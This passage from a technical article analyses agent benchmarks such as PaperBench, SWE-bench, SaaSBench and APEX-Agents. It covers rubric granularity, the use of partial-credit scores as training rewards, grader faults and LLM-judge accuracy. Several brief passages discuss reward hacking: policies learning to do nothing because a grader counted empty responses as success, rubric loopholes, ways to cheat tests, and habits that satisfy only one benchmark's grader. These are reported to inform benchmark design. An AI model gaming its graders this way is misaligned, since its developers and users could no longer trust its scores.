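| Functional reward encodings | 636 | 437 | 306 | 124 | 7 | 3.2 |
| Refined coreset selection | 1,471 | 916 | 485 | 410 | 21 | 2.6 |
| What Will My Model Forget? | 1,146 | 921 | 872 | 28 | 21 | 5.1 |
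| Training PINNs | 2,551 | 1,963 | 126 | 1,815 | 22 | 4.3 |
| All 20 papers | 11,218 | 8,316 | 3,674 | 4,076 | 566 | 3.9 |

The rubrics differ far more in size than in how finely they split each criterion. They range from 69 to 1,963 leaves. The mean is 416 but the median is 192, because five papers account for 65% of all leaves.

The largest rubric is for a study of physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which learn to solve differential equations. Of its 1,963 leaves, 1,815 are Execution leaves, which is 45% of all the Execution leaves in the benchmark. A rubric would have this many if it listed every training configuration separately. An agent would normally run such configurations in a loop, so a single bug could cause hundreds of leaves to fail, and fixing it could make them all pass.

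Starace and colleagues acknowledge that 20 papers is a small set, but point out that the rubrics test thousands of separate requirements. This defence is reasonable when the benchmark is used to measure a model, although requirements within one paper are far from independent. The defence is weaker for training, because the 8,316 leaves still provide only 20 tasks.

### Which leaves told attempts apart in 2025

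Overall, 44% of the leaves are Code Development, 49% are Execution and 7% are Result Match. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the main 2025 experiments, averaged 21.0%, almost all from Code Development leaves. All the models in the table below are now old, so the scores show how the rubric worked for agents of that time.

| Attempt | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
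| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, main setup | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, main setup | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| o1, unable to stop early | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, unable to stop early, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Best of three human attempts, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

These averages limit how often two attempts can get different verdicts on a leaf. If a model meets a leaf with probability *q*, two independent attempts differ on it with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Variation in difficulty across leaves can only lower the average of this probability below its value at the mean *q*. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two attempts at the same paper therefore differed on at most 46% of Code Development leaves, 3.5% of Execution leaves and 1.4% of Result Match leaves, by weight.

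The same reasoning applies to GRPO. In groups of eight rollouts by this model, on average at least 86% of Execution leaves and about 95% of Result Match leaves would fail in all eight. These two types make up more than half of the written leaves, so more than half rarely helped to compare attempts. Without the PINN paper, the two types would make up 44% of the total.

There can still be a few large differences when the average is low. If only one attempt in a group has a working script, many Execution leaves may pass at once and decide the comparison. In the PINN rubric, a missing script alone causes 1,837 of the 1,963 leaves to fail. The branch weights limit the effect on the grade.

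Execution and Result Match leaves were more informative about the human attempts because people got further with the experiments. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were working towards PhDs in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three attempts reached 41.4% overall after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The human score on Execution leaves was 20.4%, so two similar attempts could differ on up to 32% of them.

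### What repeated attempts show

Starace and colleagues published the scores of 539 runs from nine combinations of model and agent program. The highest score is 68.0%, so under an all-pass rule every run would have scored 0, and a policy trained on them with GRPO would have learned nothing.

Scoring with the tree almost eliminates ties. The runs form 180 groups, each with two or three attempts by one agent at one paper. Only three groups have identical scores to three decimal places, and two of those include a disqualified run. PaperBench's partial credit therefore produced different scores across attempts even when agents failed at most of the task.

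For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main setup, the best and worst of three runs at the same paper were 11 points apart on average. On the coreset paper, its runs scored 12.8%, 10.3% and 36.4%. Starace and colleagues recommend several runs per paper because of this variation. Averaging over 20 papers makes the overall result much steadier, with a standard error of 0.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That was precise enough to rank Claude clearly above o1, which scored 13.2%, even though Claude's scores on a single paper could differ by much more than the gap between the two models.

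Some differences were too small to mean much. In the main setup, o1 scored 6.0%, 5.7% and 5.6% on a paper about text generation, and 44.8%, 22.9% and 9.8% on the paper about masks. GRPO would treat these two groups almost alike:

| o1's three runs | Range | Advantages under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation: 6.0%, 5.7%, 5.6% | 0.4 points | +1.37, −0.39, −0.98 |
| Masks: 44.8%, 22.9%, 9.8% | 35.0 points | +1.31, −0.20, −1.11 |

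The text-generation rubric has 121 leaves, so an average leaf is worth 0.8 points, twice the range of the three runs' scores. One or two verdicts on minor leaves could have produced the whole difference. The judge can also grade the same submission differently each time. Ties are therefore rare partly because the submissions differ in quality and partly because of noise, and the published scores don't show how much each contributes.

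### Which leaves discriminate in 2026

Newer models have nearly exhausted the Code Development leaves. PaperBench has a cheaper variant called Code-Dev, which skips the reproduction run and grades only these leaves. In 2025, o1 scored 43.4% on it. In August 2026 Qwen, the Alibaba group that develops the Qwen models, published the following Code-Dev results, averaged over three runs and graded by Claude Opus 4.6:

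| Model | Code-Dev score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8% |

The change of judge makes the exact gain since 2025 uncertain, and none of these scores is comparable with the 21.0% from the full benchmark. But at a score of 93%, two attempts by the same model would differ on average on at most 13% of Code Development leaves by weight. In groups of eight attempts, an average of at least 56% of the leaves by weight would pass in all eight.

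Starace and colleagues foresaw two ways scores could rise without better replication. The original code for almost all the papers is online, so later models may have learned it in training. They also could not rule out loopholes in the rubrics, because the rubrics have so many leaves.

Some research uses only the Code Development leaves. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) tests whether a library of code snippets from related papers helps agents. It uses the Code-Dev rubrics of only five papers, which have 36 to 306 leaves each and 590 in total, or 7% of the benchmark. The paper lists PaperBench's high cost and variance as limitations, and it reports the best of three runs.

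Scores on the full benchmark are much lower. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AiScientist, which coordinates several agents through shared files. It scored 33.7% with GLM-5 and 30.5% with Gemini 3 Flash, while OpenAI's Codex agent scored 29.5% with GPT-5.5. These agents had 24 hours and a different GPU from the 2025 agents, and GPT-5.4 was the judge. The best full score in 2025 was 26.0%, from o1's 36-hour runs. Full scores have risen far less than Code-Dev scores, although the 2026 results for the two cover different models. This is probably because most of the missing credit is now in Execution and Result Match leaves.

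The PINN paper offers some support for this. With GLM-5, AiScientist scored 58.8% on it, while two simpler agent programs scored 25.8% and 22.2%. That 33-point lead was AiScientist's largest on any paper with GLM-5. Its largest lead with Gemini 3 Flash, 19 points, was also on the PINN paper. Execution leaves probably account for much of the gap, since they make up 92% of the PINN leaves, though heavy weights on the code branches could also have contributed.

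The newer *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to 93 papers in fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. It also reruns each submission from a clean start and divides the leaves into modelling, execution and validation, which checks whether the results support the paper's claim. Validation appears to be the hardest of the three. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.7% on modelling, 69.4% on execution and 52.8% on validation. The averages for all ten agents were 62.7%, 61.8% and 42.9%.

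Attempts that were good in other respects still differed on validation leaves. In 304 attempts the agent scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, but their average validation score was only 58.4%, and just 53 of them scored above 90% overall. This is indirect evidence about PaperBench, because the tasks come from other sciences, the agents receive a detailed specification of the experiment, and Wu and colleagues allow fractional scores on leaves. Still, execution scores near 70% are far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.8% in 2025.

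If PaperBench follows the same pattern, its effective resolution will fall as models improve, because it has only 566 Result Match leaves, an average of 28 per paper. The drop will be steepest for rubrics made up mostly of Code Development leaves. If a policy always writes correct code, only 49 of the 921 leaves in the rubric for *What Will My Model Forget?* can still separate its attempts, and only 11 leaves can in the rubric for the stochastic interpolants paper. The PINN rubric would still have 1,837 such leaves, though many of them may pass or fail together.

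## How finely other agent benchmarks grade

PaperBench has an average of 416 leaves per task. Most other agent benchmarks have far fewer checks. Several of the best known give one verdict per task, and many expert rubrics have between 4 and 26 criteria. A few benchmarks have hundreds of automatic tests. Many benchmarks with detailed checks still count a task as passed in their headline scores only if every check passes, so those scores don't show partial success.

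### One verdict per task

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. After the agent edits a project's code, a program runs the tests that failed because of the problem and the tests that already passed and should still pass. The agent solves the task only if all of them pass. Terminal-Bench 2.0 applies the same rule to 89 command-line tasks. In tau2-bench, the agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The grader checks the final state of the company's records and, in some tasks, whether the agent told the customer certain facts. If any check fails, the agent scores 0.

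Grading the final state lets the agent choose how to complete the task, but the comparison can be strict. ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 516 enterprise-support tasks, requires the final records to match a reference. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) points out that an agent fails if it makes the right decision but records it with nonstandard field values.

Scoring bug repairs by the share of tests passed would turn a test suite's verdict into a graded score, but it works badly as a reward. If a problem has 2 failing tests and 48 that already pass, an agent that changes nothing scores 48/50, or 0.96. An agent that gets one of the two failing tests to pass but breaks two others scores 47/50, or 0.94, so a half-finished repair would earn less than doing nothing.

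*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit by dividing 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks instead of grading against a list of criteria. Each task would take an expert between a few minutes and several weeks. The agent submits numbers, and a program checks whether each is close enough to the published value. The agent gets credit for a task only if all its numbers are correct, but a run covers all the tasks for a paper, so the agent can still earn part of the paper's score. This avoids the work of writing and applying long rubrics. However, a paper has only 5.6 tasks on average, and on any one task a nearly correct analysis scores the same as no analysis.

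### Checkpoints

TheAgentCompany simulates a software company in which the agent writes code, uses internal websites and talks to simulated colleagues. It has 175 tasks, each with several checkpoints that carry points. Half of the score is the share of points earned, and the agent gets the other half only if it earns all of them:

$$S = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \times [\text{all points earned}]$$

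The bracket is 1 if the agent earns every point and 0 otherwise. For example, a task might give one point each for finding a budget file, asking a colleague for a missing figure, entering it in a spreadsheet, computing the total and uploading the result. An agent that never asks the colleague also fails to enter the figure and gets the wrong total. It still finds the file and uploads a spreadsheet, so it earns 2 of 5 points and scores 0.2. An agent that does everything except the upload earns 4 points and scores 0.4, while one that also uploads the result earns all 5 and scores 1.

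The bonus for completion changes what GRPO learns. In a group of four rollouts that earn 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, a reward equal to the share of points gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. With TheAgentCompany's formula, they are −0.88, −0.56, −0.24 and +1.69. The 4-point rollout, which missed only the upload, gets a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely. If no rollout completes the task, the formula halves every score, so the advantages are the same as without the bonus.

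### The share of tests passed

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a compiled program that it can run but not read, and the program's documentation. The agent must write new code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg and the database SQLite. Another agent wrote the tests by trying inputs on each original program and recording what the program did. There are 248,853 tests in total, with a median of 770 per program.

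The headline score is the share of programs that pass every test. In May 2026, all nine models that Yang and colleagues tried scored 0%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Yang and colleagues also report the share of tests passed, but they recommend it only for comparing models, because one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. They say this share does not reliably reflect how much of a program works.

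The tests form a flat list with equal weights, so a feature with 200 tests counts 20 times as much as one with 10. An agent that perfects a heavily tested feature can outscore one that builds the rest of the program, and GRPO would favour the worse attempt.

### Flat lists of expert criteria

When a program can't easily check the work, experts usually write a rubric and a judge applies it. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) has 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Each task has 1 to 10 criteria, 4.06 on average, and the experts included only requirements that an acceptable answer must meet. Investment banking tasks have the fewest, 2.93 on average, because many of them ask for a single figure. The agent may have to update dozens of cells in a financial model to find that figure, but the rubric checks only the result.

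*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes CoreCraft, a simulation of customer support at a fictional seller of computer parts. The data company Surge AI built it with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. A typical criterion requires the response to point out that a power supply is too weak for a graphics card. The paper doesn't report the number of criteria per task. During training the judge grades the agent's final response, so it can miss a wrong change to the records if the response doesn't mention it.

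Rubrics for phone agents are somewhat longer. *iOSWorld* (2026) has 133 tasks and 1,123 criteria, an average of 8.4 per task. Tasks that involve several apps average 9.4.

ComplexConstraints, also from Surge AI, has more criteria per task but doesn't test agents. Each prompt asks for a single piece of writing or a plan that must meet many conditions, such as a schedule with conflicting requirements. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues published 75 prompts with 1,559 criteria, about 21 each, in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026). They warn against splitting criteria as finely as possible, because this can give credit to answers that are confidently wrong. For example, a schedule may list every required name, room and time but still put two meetings in the same room at the same time. They recommend criteria that test the smallest meaningful unit.

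Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, cover agents that search the web and write long reports. The benchmark has 101 questions with 20 to 43 criteria each, 2,593 in total. Weights run from −5 to 5, and the negative ones penalise errors such as false statements. The score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if the report meets criterion *j*, 0.5 if it partly meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator counts only the positive weights, so a report with enough errors can score below zero.

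Sharma and colleagues call criteria with a weight of 4 or 5 mandatory, but the scoring formula doesn't require a report to meet them. If a question has 25 positive criteria with an average weight of 3, a report that misses one criterion of weight 5 and meets all the others scores 70/75, or 93%, even though it is fundamentally flawed by the benchmark's definition. An all-pass rule over the mandatory criteria would fail this report, but it would also remove partial credit for those criteria.

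### Trees and dependency graphs

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) tests web-search agents with a separate rubric tree for each of its 130 tasks. Sharma and colleagues put the average at 50 checks per task. Nodes can be parallel or sequential, where a failure at one step blocks the later ones. If a critical node fails, its parent scores zero, while non-critical nodes earn partial credit. The tree can therefore combine an all-pass rule for the essentials with a graded score for everything else, which PaperBench's weighted averages can't do.

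DevAI has 55 tasks in which an agent builds a small AI system. The tasks have 365 requirements in total, about 6.6 each, and some requirements depend on others. The benchmark reports both the share of requirements met when each is judged separately and the share met when a requirement counts only if those it depends on are also met.

*SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger graph. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a complete business application from a specification averaging 4,363 lines. The benchmark has 5,370 checks, an average of 179 per task, and 6,167 dependencies between them. Each check is a short series of steps, such as logging in, sending a request and inspecting the reply. Some checks require every step to pass, while others, called weighted, give partial credit. For example, an agent earns 4.5 points on a 6-point weighted check if three of its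 four steps pass.

If a prerequisite fails, the grader skips every check that depends on it. Skipped checks score 0, but their points stay in the denominator. The table shows the effect on a small invented application in which nobody can log in. The flat list uses the same checks without dependencies.

| Check | Depends on | Points available | Graph score | Flat-list score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
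| Server responds | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Database tables exist | Server | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Users can log in | Tables | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| User can create, read, edit and delete a ticket | Login | 6 | 0 (skipped) | 0 |
| Server refuses to let users delete other people's tickets | Login | 4 | 0 (skipped) | 4 |
| Home page has a clear layout | Server | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 20 | 7 (35%) | 11 (55%) |

The flat list gives 4 points for a security feature that may not exist, since a server that refuses every request also refuses the forbidden one. The graph prevents this, but it also gives no credit for anything the agent got right after the point of failure. Two attempts with the same login bug both score 35%, even if one has perfect code for tickets and the other has none, so GRPO could not favor the better one.

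A skipped check lowers the score as much as a failed one, so Ren and colleagues' claim that skipping checks avoids penalising the same basic error repeatedly holds only for the diagnosis of what went wrong. If the grader removed skipped checks from the denominator, this application would score 7/10, or 70%, and an application with fewer working features could score higher than one with more.

The denominator changes only when the judge model is unavailable, because the grader then removes the affected check. Without the layout check, the same application would score 5/18, or 28%. This is a reasonable way to handle an outage for a leaderboard, but in training the outage alone could change which rollout in a group scores higher.

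Agents usually fail early in SaaSBench. Ren and colleagues examined 480 parts of the applications built by two agents. In 63.5%, the software never ran reliably, and in another 32.1% it responded but lacked working foundations. For those agents, many of the 179 checks per task could not distinguish one attempt from another.

### The benchmarks compared

| Benchmark | Tasks | Checks per task | Depth | Headline score | Checks public? | Training set? |
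|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Varies | Flat | All tests pass | Yes | Not in Verified |
| tau2-bench | About 280 | A few | Flat | All checks pass | Yes | Yes, a split of its tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | A few | Flat | All tests pass | Yes | No |
| ReplicationBench | 111 | One or more numbers | Flat | All numbers correct, averaged by paper | Yes | No |
| TheAgentCompany | 175 | Several | Flat | Tasks completed, with a partial score | Yes | No |
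| ProgramBench | 200 | 770 (median) | Flat | All tests pass | Yes | No |
| APEX-Agents | 480 | 4.1 | Flat | All criteria met | Yes | No |
| CoreCraft | 150 held out | Not reported | Flat | All criteria met | Not announced | 1,000 tasks |
| ComplexConstraints | 75 | 20.8 | Flat | All criteria met | Yes | 1,000 prompts |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 25.7 | Flat | Weighted share | Yes | No |
| Mind2Web 2 | 130 | About 50 | Tree | Tasks completed, with a partial score | At least partly | No |
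| DevAI | 55 | 6.6 | Graph | Share of requirements met | Yes | No |
| SaaSBench | 30 | 179 | Graph | Share of points | Yes | No |

Public checks matter more for training than an archive of old verdicts, because a developer needs new verdicts on the policy's own attempts. An archive would still be useful for research, because outsiders could measure effective resolution by comparing repeated attempts by the same model.

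### What the headline leaves out

ComplexConstraints loses much of its grading detail in the headline score. For each set of a model's answers, the judge gives 1,559 verdicts, which the all-pass rule reduces to 75. The best model on the June 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on 40.4% of the prompts. It could have met anywhere from about 40% to 97% of all criteria, depending on whether its failed answers missed nearly everything or just one criterion each. Two models scored 0%, and either could have met up to 95% of the criteria. The headline score also separates the top models poorly. The top seven scored between 33.6% and 40.4%, and with 75 prompts the standard error of each score can be close to 6 points.

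A reward based on the same rule would be useless for a weak policy. On similar prompts, an untrained Qwen model with 4 billion parameters met 57.9% of the criteria. If it met each criterion independently at that rate, it would satisfy all 19 criteria of a typical prompt about once in 32,000 attempts.

Vidgen and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash, the leading model in their tests on APEX-Agents, fully solved 24.0% of the tasks and met 39.5% of the criteria. Their leaderboard counts a task only if the model meets every criterion, because a client can't use an answer that lacks something essential. They say the share of criteria met can be more informative for training.

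SaaSBench's headline score is the average share of points a model earns, although the benchmark calls it pass@1, which normally means the share of tasks solved in one attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result, at 20.7%, but may not have completed any of the applications.

A developer that has a benchmark's verdicts on individual criteria can use them for training even when the headline score is an all-pass rate. Surge AI reports all-pass rates on the leaderboards for CoreCraft and ComplexConstraints, but it used the share of criteria met as the reward in its training runs with both.

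### Faults in the graders

*Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, an audit of agent benchmarks, found faults that could misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. SWE-bench Verified had too few tests for some problems, so incorrect repairs could pass. tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, counted empty responses as successes, which can happen on tasks where the right outcome is to leave the records unchanged. This fault inflates some leaderboard scores, and in a training reward it would teach the policy to do nothing on those tasks.

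Benchmark builders can test a grader by giving it work they know is right or wrong. Ren and colleagues required the original open-source application to pass its full set of checks, with some leeway for those that use a judge. This catches impossible requirements but not checks that are too easy to pass. For ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues removed every test that the original program failed and every test that a dummy program passed. An earlier automatic filter for weak tests had already reduced the share that the dummy could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%.

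The quality of ProgramBench's tests is still disputed. Vetto, a company that builds similar tasks, examined the released benchmark and designed a 50-task replacement. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the original had duplicate tests, faulty environments and ways to cheat. Vetto is promoting its own product, but the complaint about duplicates is important for training because repeated tests multiply the credit for a single behaviour. Vetto removes duplicates so that extra tests cover more behaviour.

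Expert rubrics contain errors too. Vidgen and colleagues gave 96 APEX-Agents tasks to experts who had not worked on them and asked them to complete the tasks from scratch. In 10% of these tasks, the prompt, rubric or other task information had minor problems. The researchers then applied the corrections to the rest of the benchmark.

Faulty criteria do far more damage under an all-pass rule than under an equally weighted sum. If 1% of criteria wrongly reject correct work, and the errors are independent, an all-pass rule makes about 4% of tasks with four criteria and 19% of tasks with 21 criteria impossible to solve. Under an equally weighted sum of 21 criteria, one faulty criterion only lowers every attempt's score by 1/21, which has no effect on training with GRPO.

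### Four requirements for training

A benchmark suited to training with partial credit needs a graded score, enough tasks of suitable difficulty, and a grader that a developer can run cheaply many thousands of times.

Checkpoints, the share of tests passed, rubrics and graphs all provide a graded score. Most final-state and bug-repair benchmarks don't, and the SWE-bench example shows that adding one afterwards can reward the wrong behaviour. The graded score in APEX-Agents is coarse. A task with four equally weighted criteria, for example, has only five possible scores.

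**Suitable difficulty.** Vidgen and colleagues ran each agent eight times on every APEX-Agents task, so their results give a direct estimate of how often an all-pass reward would leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. GPT-5.2 succeeded at least once on 40.0% of the tasks and on all eight attempts on 11.0%, so it had both successes and failures on 29.0%. On the other 71%, an all-pass reward would have given all eight attempts the same reward. Across the eight models, this share ranged from 69% to 90%. Partial credit would reduce it, but not for tasks with only one criterion.

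The weaker open models generally had more ties than the stronger ones, with 86% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 90% for GPT-OSS-120B. Task writers often adjust tasks until leading models struggle with them, as they did for APEX-Agents and ComplexConstraints. Such tasks test those models well but are often a poor source of all-pass rewards for a smaller model. SWE-bench Verified is now too easy for the strongest models, which solve most of its tasks. SaaSBench was too hard for the agents Ren and colleagues tested, and its graph sets most checks to zero when the application doesn't start.

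Training needs enough tasks, and the test sets in the comparison table have only 30 to 500 each. A training run that uses 32 tasks per step would use every task in SaaSBench in one step. Surge AI's training sets are larger but still modest, with 1,000 tasks each. Some research-question datasets have far more tasks and shorter rubrics. ResearchQA has about 21,400 questions with roughly 7.5 criteria each, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For coding tasks, automatic test generation could help. Yang and colleagues' method needs only a repository that produces a working program, and they say it can generate training data as well as tests.

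**Graders are easiest to rerun when they are ordinary programs**, because they need no judge. ReplicationBench only compares numbers, and ProgramBench runs tests. SaaSBench uses a judge for 402 of its 18,196 grading steps, but it must start a full application with a database for each attempt. Rubrics need a judge for every attempt, and many benchmarks call it once for each criterion. At one call per criterion, a group of 16 rollouts would need about 65 verdicts on an average APEX-Agents task and 411 on an average ResearchRubrics question.

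Each form of grading has a drawback as a training reward. Final-state checks are cheap and easy to repeat, but they provide a useful signal only if the policy sometimes succeeds. Checkpoints avoid that problem, but TheAgentCompany, which uses them, has too few tasks for a long training run. Automatic test suites offer the most detail at the lowest grading cost, if someone removes duplicates and balances the features. Flat rubrics can cover work that programs can't grade, and they are the only form here with sizeable purpose-built training sets. Dependency graphs give the most careful partial credit, but SaaSBench and DevAI, which use them, have only 85 tasks in total.

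### Training on the test

A developer who trains on a benchmark can no longer use it as a fair test. The model may learn the answers to particular tasks, or habits that satisfy only that benchmark's grader. WalkingLabs warns in its course notes, *B.3 RL Post-Training and Agentic RL Benchmarks*, that a private test set also becomes a training set if developers use it to tune prompts or design rewards.

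Developers usually build separate training tasks, which prevents the policy from memorising the test answers. Surge AI wrote 1,000 training prompts for ComplexConstraints that don't overlap with the 75 public ones. For CoreCraft, it randomly divided the available tasks into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing. Both CoreCraft sets use the same fictional company, tools and records, so a higher score on the 150 test tasks shows only that the policy can handle new requests within that company. Surge AI also ran several tests from other sources, which are needed to show whether the policy learned anything more general.

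The same issue would arise if a developer split APEX-Agents into training and test sets. Its 480 tasks belong to 33 simulated projects, each with about 166 files, so a random split of tasks would put the same client files in both sets. Holding out whole projects would be safer, but holding out seven would leave only about 380 tasks for training.

Another option is to train on one dataset and test on a benchmark that other people built. *Dr.Credit* (2026) trains research agents with rubrics and uses the 101 ResearchRubrics questions only for evaluation. This keeps the test separate from the training data, although training on rubrics may still teach general habits that judges reward.

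New tasks don't fully solve the problem if their material is already public. ProgramBench's programs are open source, so models may have seen the original code before any reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues tested for memorised code by requiring agents to use a different programming language from the original. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell, those of three GPT models rose by 4.2 points each, and most of the others barely changed. The fall may reflect some memorisation, but the two Claude models may also have been worse at the languages they switched to. Vetto argues that having seen a program's code doesn't mean a model can reconstruct it from the program's behaviour. Even so, a developer measuring progress after training would do better to reserve programs written after the model's training data ends.

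## How accurately judges grade small criteria

Language models apply many of these rubrics, and a common argument for splitting criteria is that each verdict becomes easier. *Prosa* (Malaquias Jr. et al., 2026), a paper on grading chats in Brazilian Portuguese, argues that a judge giving an overall score must combine many aspects of quality into one number, whereas a verdict on a single criterion is simpler. But a narrower question doesn't give the judge less to read. To decide whether an agent ever edited a file it hadn't opened, for example, the judge may have to go through the agent's whole log. Comparisons with human graders suggest that the best judges handle most single criteria well, and that their accuracy depends at least as much on the evidence they must examine as on how finely the rubric is split.

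### Which leaves judges get right

Starace and colleagues released JudgeEval, a test for judges, with PaperBench. JudgeEval contains partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from its development set. The researchers wrote some replications from scratch and adapted the original authors' code for others. They then graded every leaf by hand and treated those grades as correct.

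Their main measure is F1, which equals 1 when every verdict is correct. It is the harmonic mean of precision (of the leaves the judge passes, the share that deserve to pass) and recall (of the leaves that deserve to pass, the share the judge passes).

| Judge model | All leaves | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
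| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The judge in the main PaperBench experiments, o3-mini, was also 83% accurate. At that rate it would misgrade about 70 of the 416 leaves in an average rubric. It did much better on Result Match leaves than on Code Development leaves, although the engineers split both types by the same 15-minute rule. For a Result Match leaf, the judge compares recorded numbers with the paper's claim. For a Code Development leaf, it must decide whether code is correct without running it, and in a large repository it sees only the ten files it ranked most relevant.

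This pattern was a problem for training the agents of 2025 on PaperBench, because their attempts differed mostly on Code Development leaves, where the judge was least reliable. All the models in the table are now old, and five papers are a small sample.

### Verdicts on reports and coding logs

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report a larger and newer test in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 human-labelled verdicts, of which 1,615 are on research reports and 843 are on coding trajectories (the full records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results). The judge grades one output against one criterion at a time. Two groups of people labelled everything independently and agreed on 90.4% of the verdicts, and the researchers rechecked the rest against the evidence.

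The agents met 83% of the coding criteria, so a judge that passed everything would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. By this measure, a judge that passes everything scores 50%, the same as guessing.

Balanced accuracy also determines how much of a real difference between two attempts shows up in the reward. Suppose a judge passes a met criterion with probability *a* and an unmet one with probability *b*, whichever attempt it is grading. If one attempt meets an additional 10% of the criteria, its expected score is higher by only (*a* − *b*) × 10%. The factor *a* − *b* equals 2*B* − 1, where *B* is the balanced accuracy.

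| Judge | Research reports | Coding trajectories | Share of a true difference kept, coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, average | 94.5% | 90.5% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% | 70% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% | 69% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% | 54% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% | 43% |
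| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% | 23% |

GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which would undo the shrinkage but not the noise from the wrong verdicts. That noise is larger relative to the difference that remains.

The best judges are about as accurate as a single human annotator. Small judges come close to the best on research reports but fall far behind on coding trajectories: Qwen3.5-9B trails GPT-5.4 by 3 points on reports and 18 on trajectories. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop on coding partly to length, since trajectories average 49,400 tokens and reports 7,100, and partly to the failed attempts, backtracking and repairs in the trajectories. The criteria for reports and trajectories also cover different things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

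Accuracy also varies by category. On research reports, every judge except Llama scored between 92% and 96% on format criteria, but scores on reasoning criteria ranged from 82% to 96%. In coding, the widest gaps were on tool use, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72% and GPT-OSS-20B 59%. That category has only about 90 criteria, so these figures are rough.

Some published errors show why a short criterion can still be hard to grade. One criterion required the agent to combine similar software tests into parameterised ones. GPT-5.4 found a few parameterised tests and passed the criterion, overlooking repetitive tests elsewhere. Another criterion required a report to use only information from 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the report's overall time frame and missed older evidence in the report. Splitting either criterion further would not help much, because the judge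 would still have to check the entire output for exceptions.

Real rubrics are probably harder to apply than these results suggest, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were subjective, lacked the necessary evidence or combined several independent conditions. Long rubrics also tend to include minor points, on which judges agree less. *Autorubric* (2026) compared verdicts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 criteria, applied to research reports from three AI systems. The two judges agreed on 74% of verdicts for the lowest-weighted criteria and 81% for the others.

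The two judges also agreed least about the strongest of the three systems. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the strongest. The weakest system's omissions were apparently obvious to both judges. If this pattern holds more generally, verdicts will become less reliable as a policy improves, which is also when fewer criteria distinguish between its attempts.

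### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

A judge can grade each criterion in a rubric with a separate call, or grade them all in a single reply. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested both methods in September 2026 with three inexpensive judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They used about 5,000 text-criterion pairs from nine human-labelled datasets, averaging five criteria per text. The texts were short, such as chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies, and none came from agent tasks.

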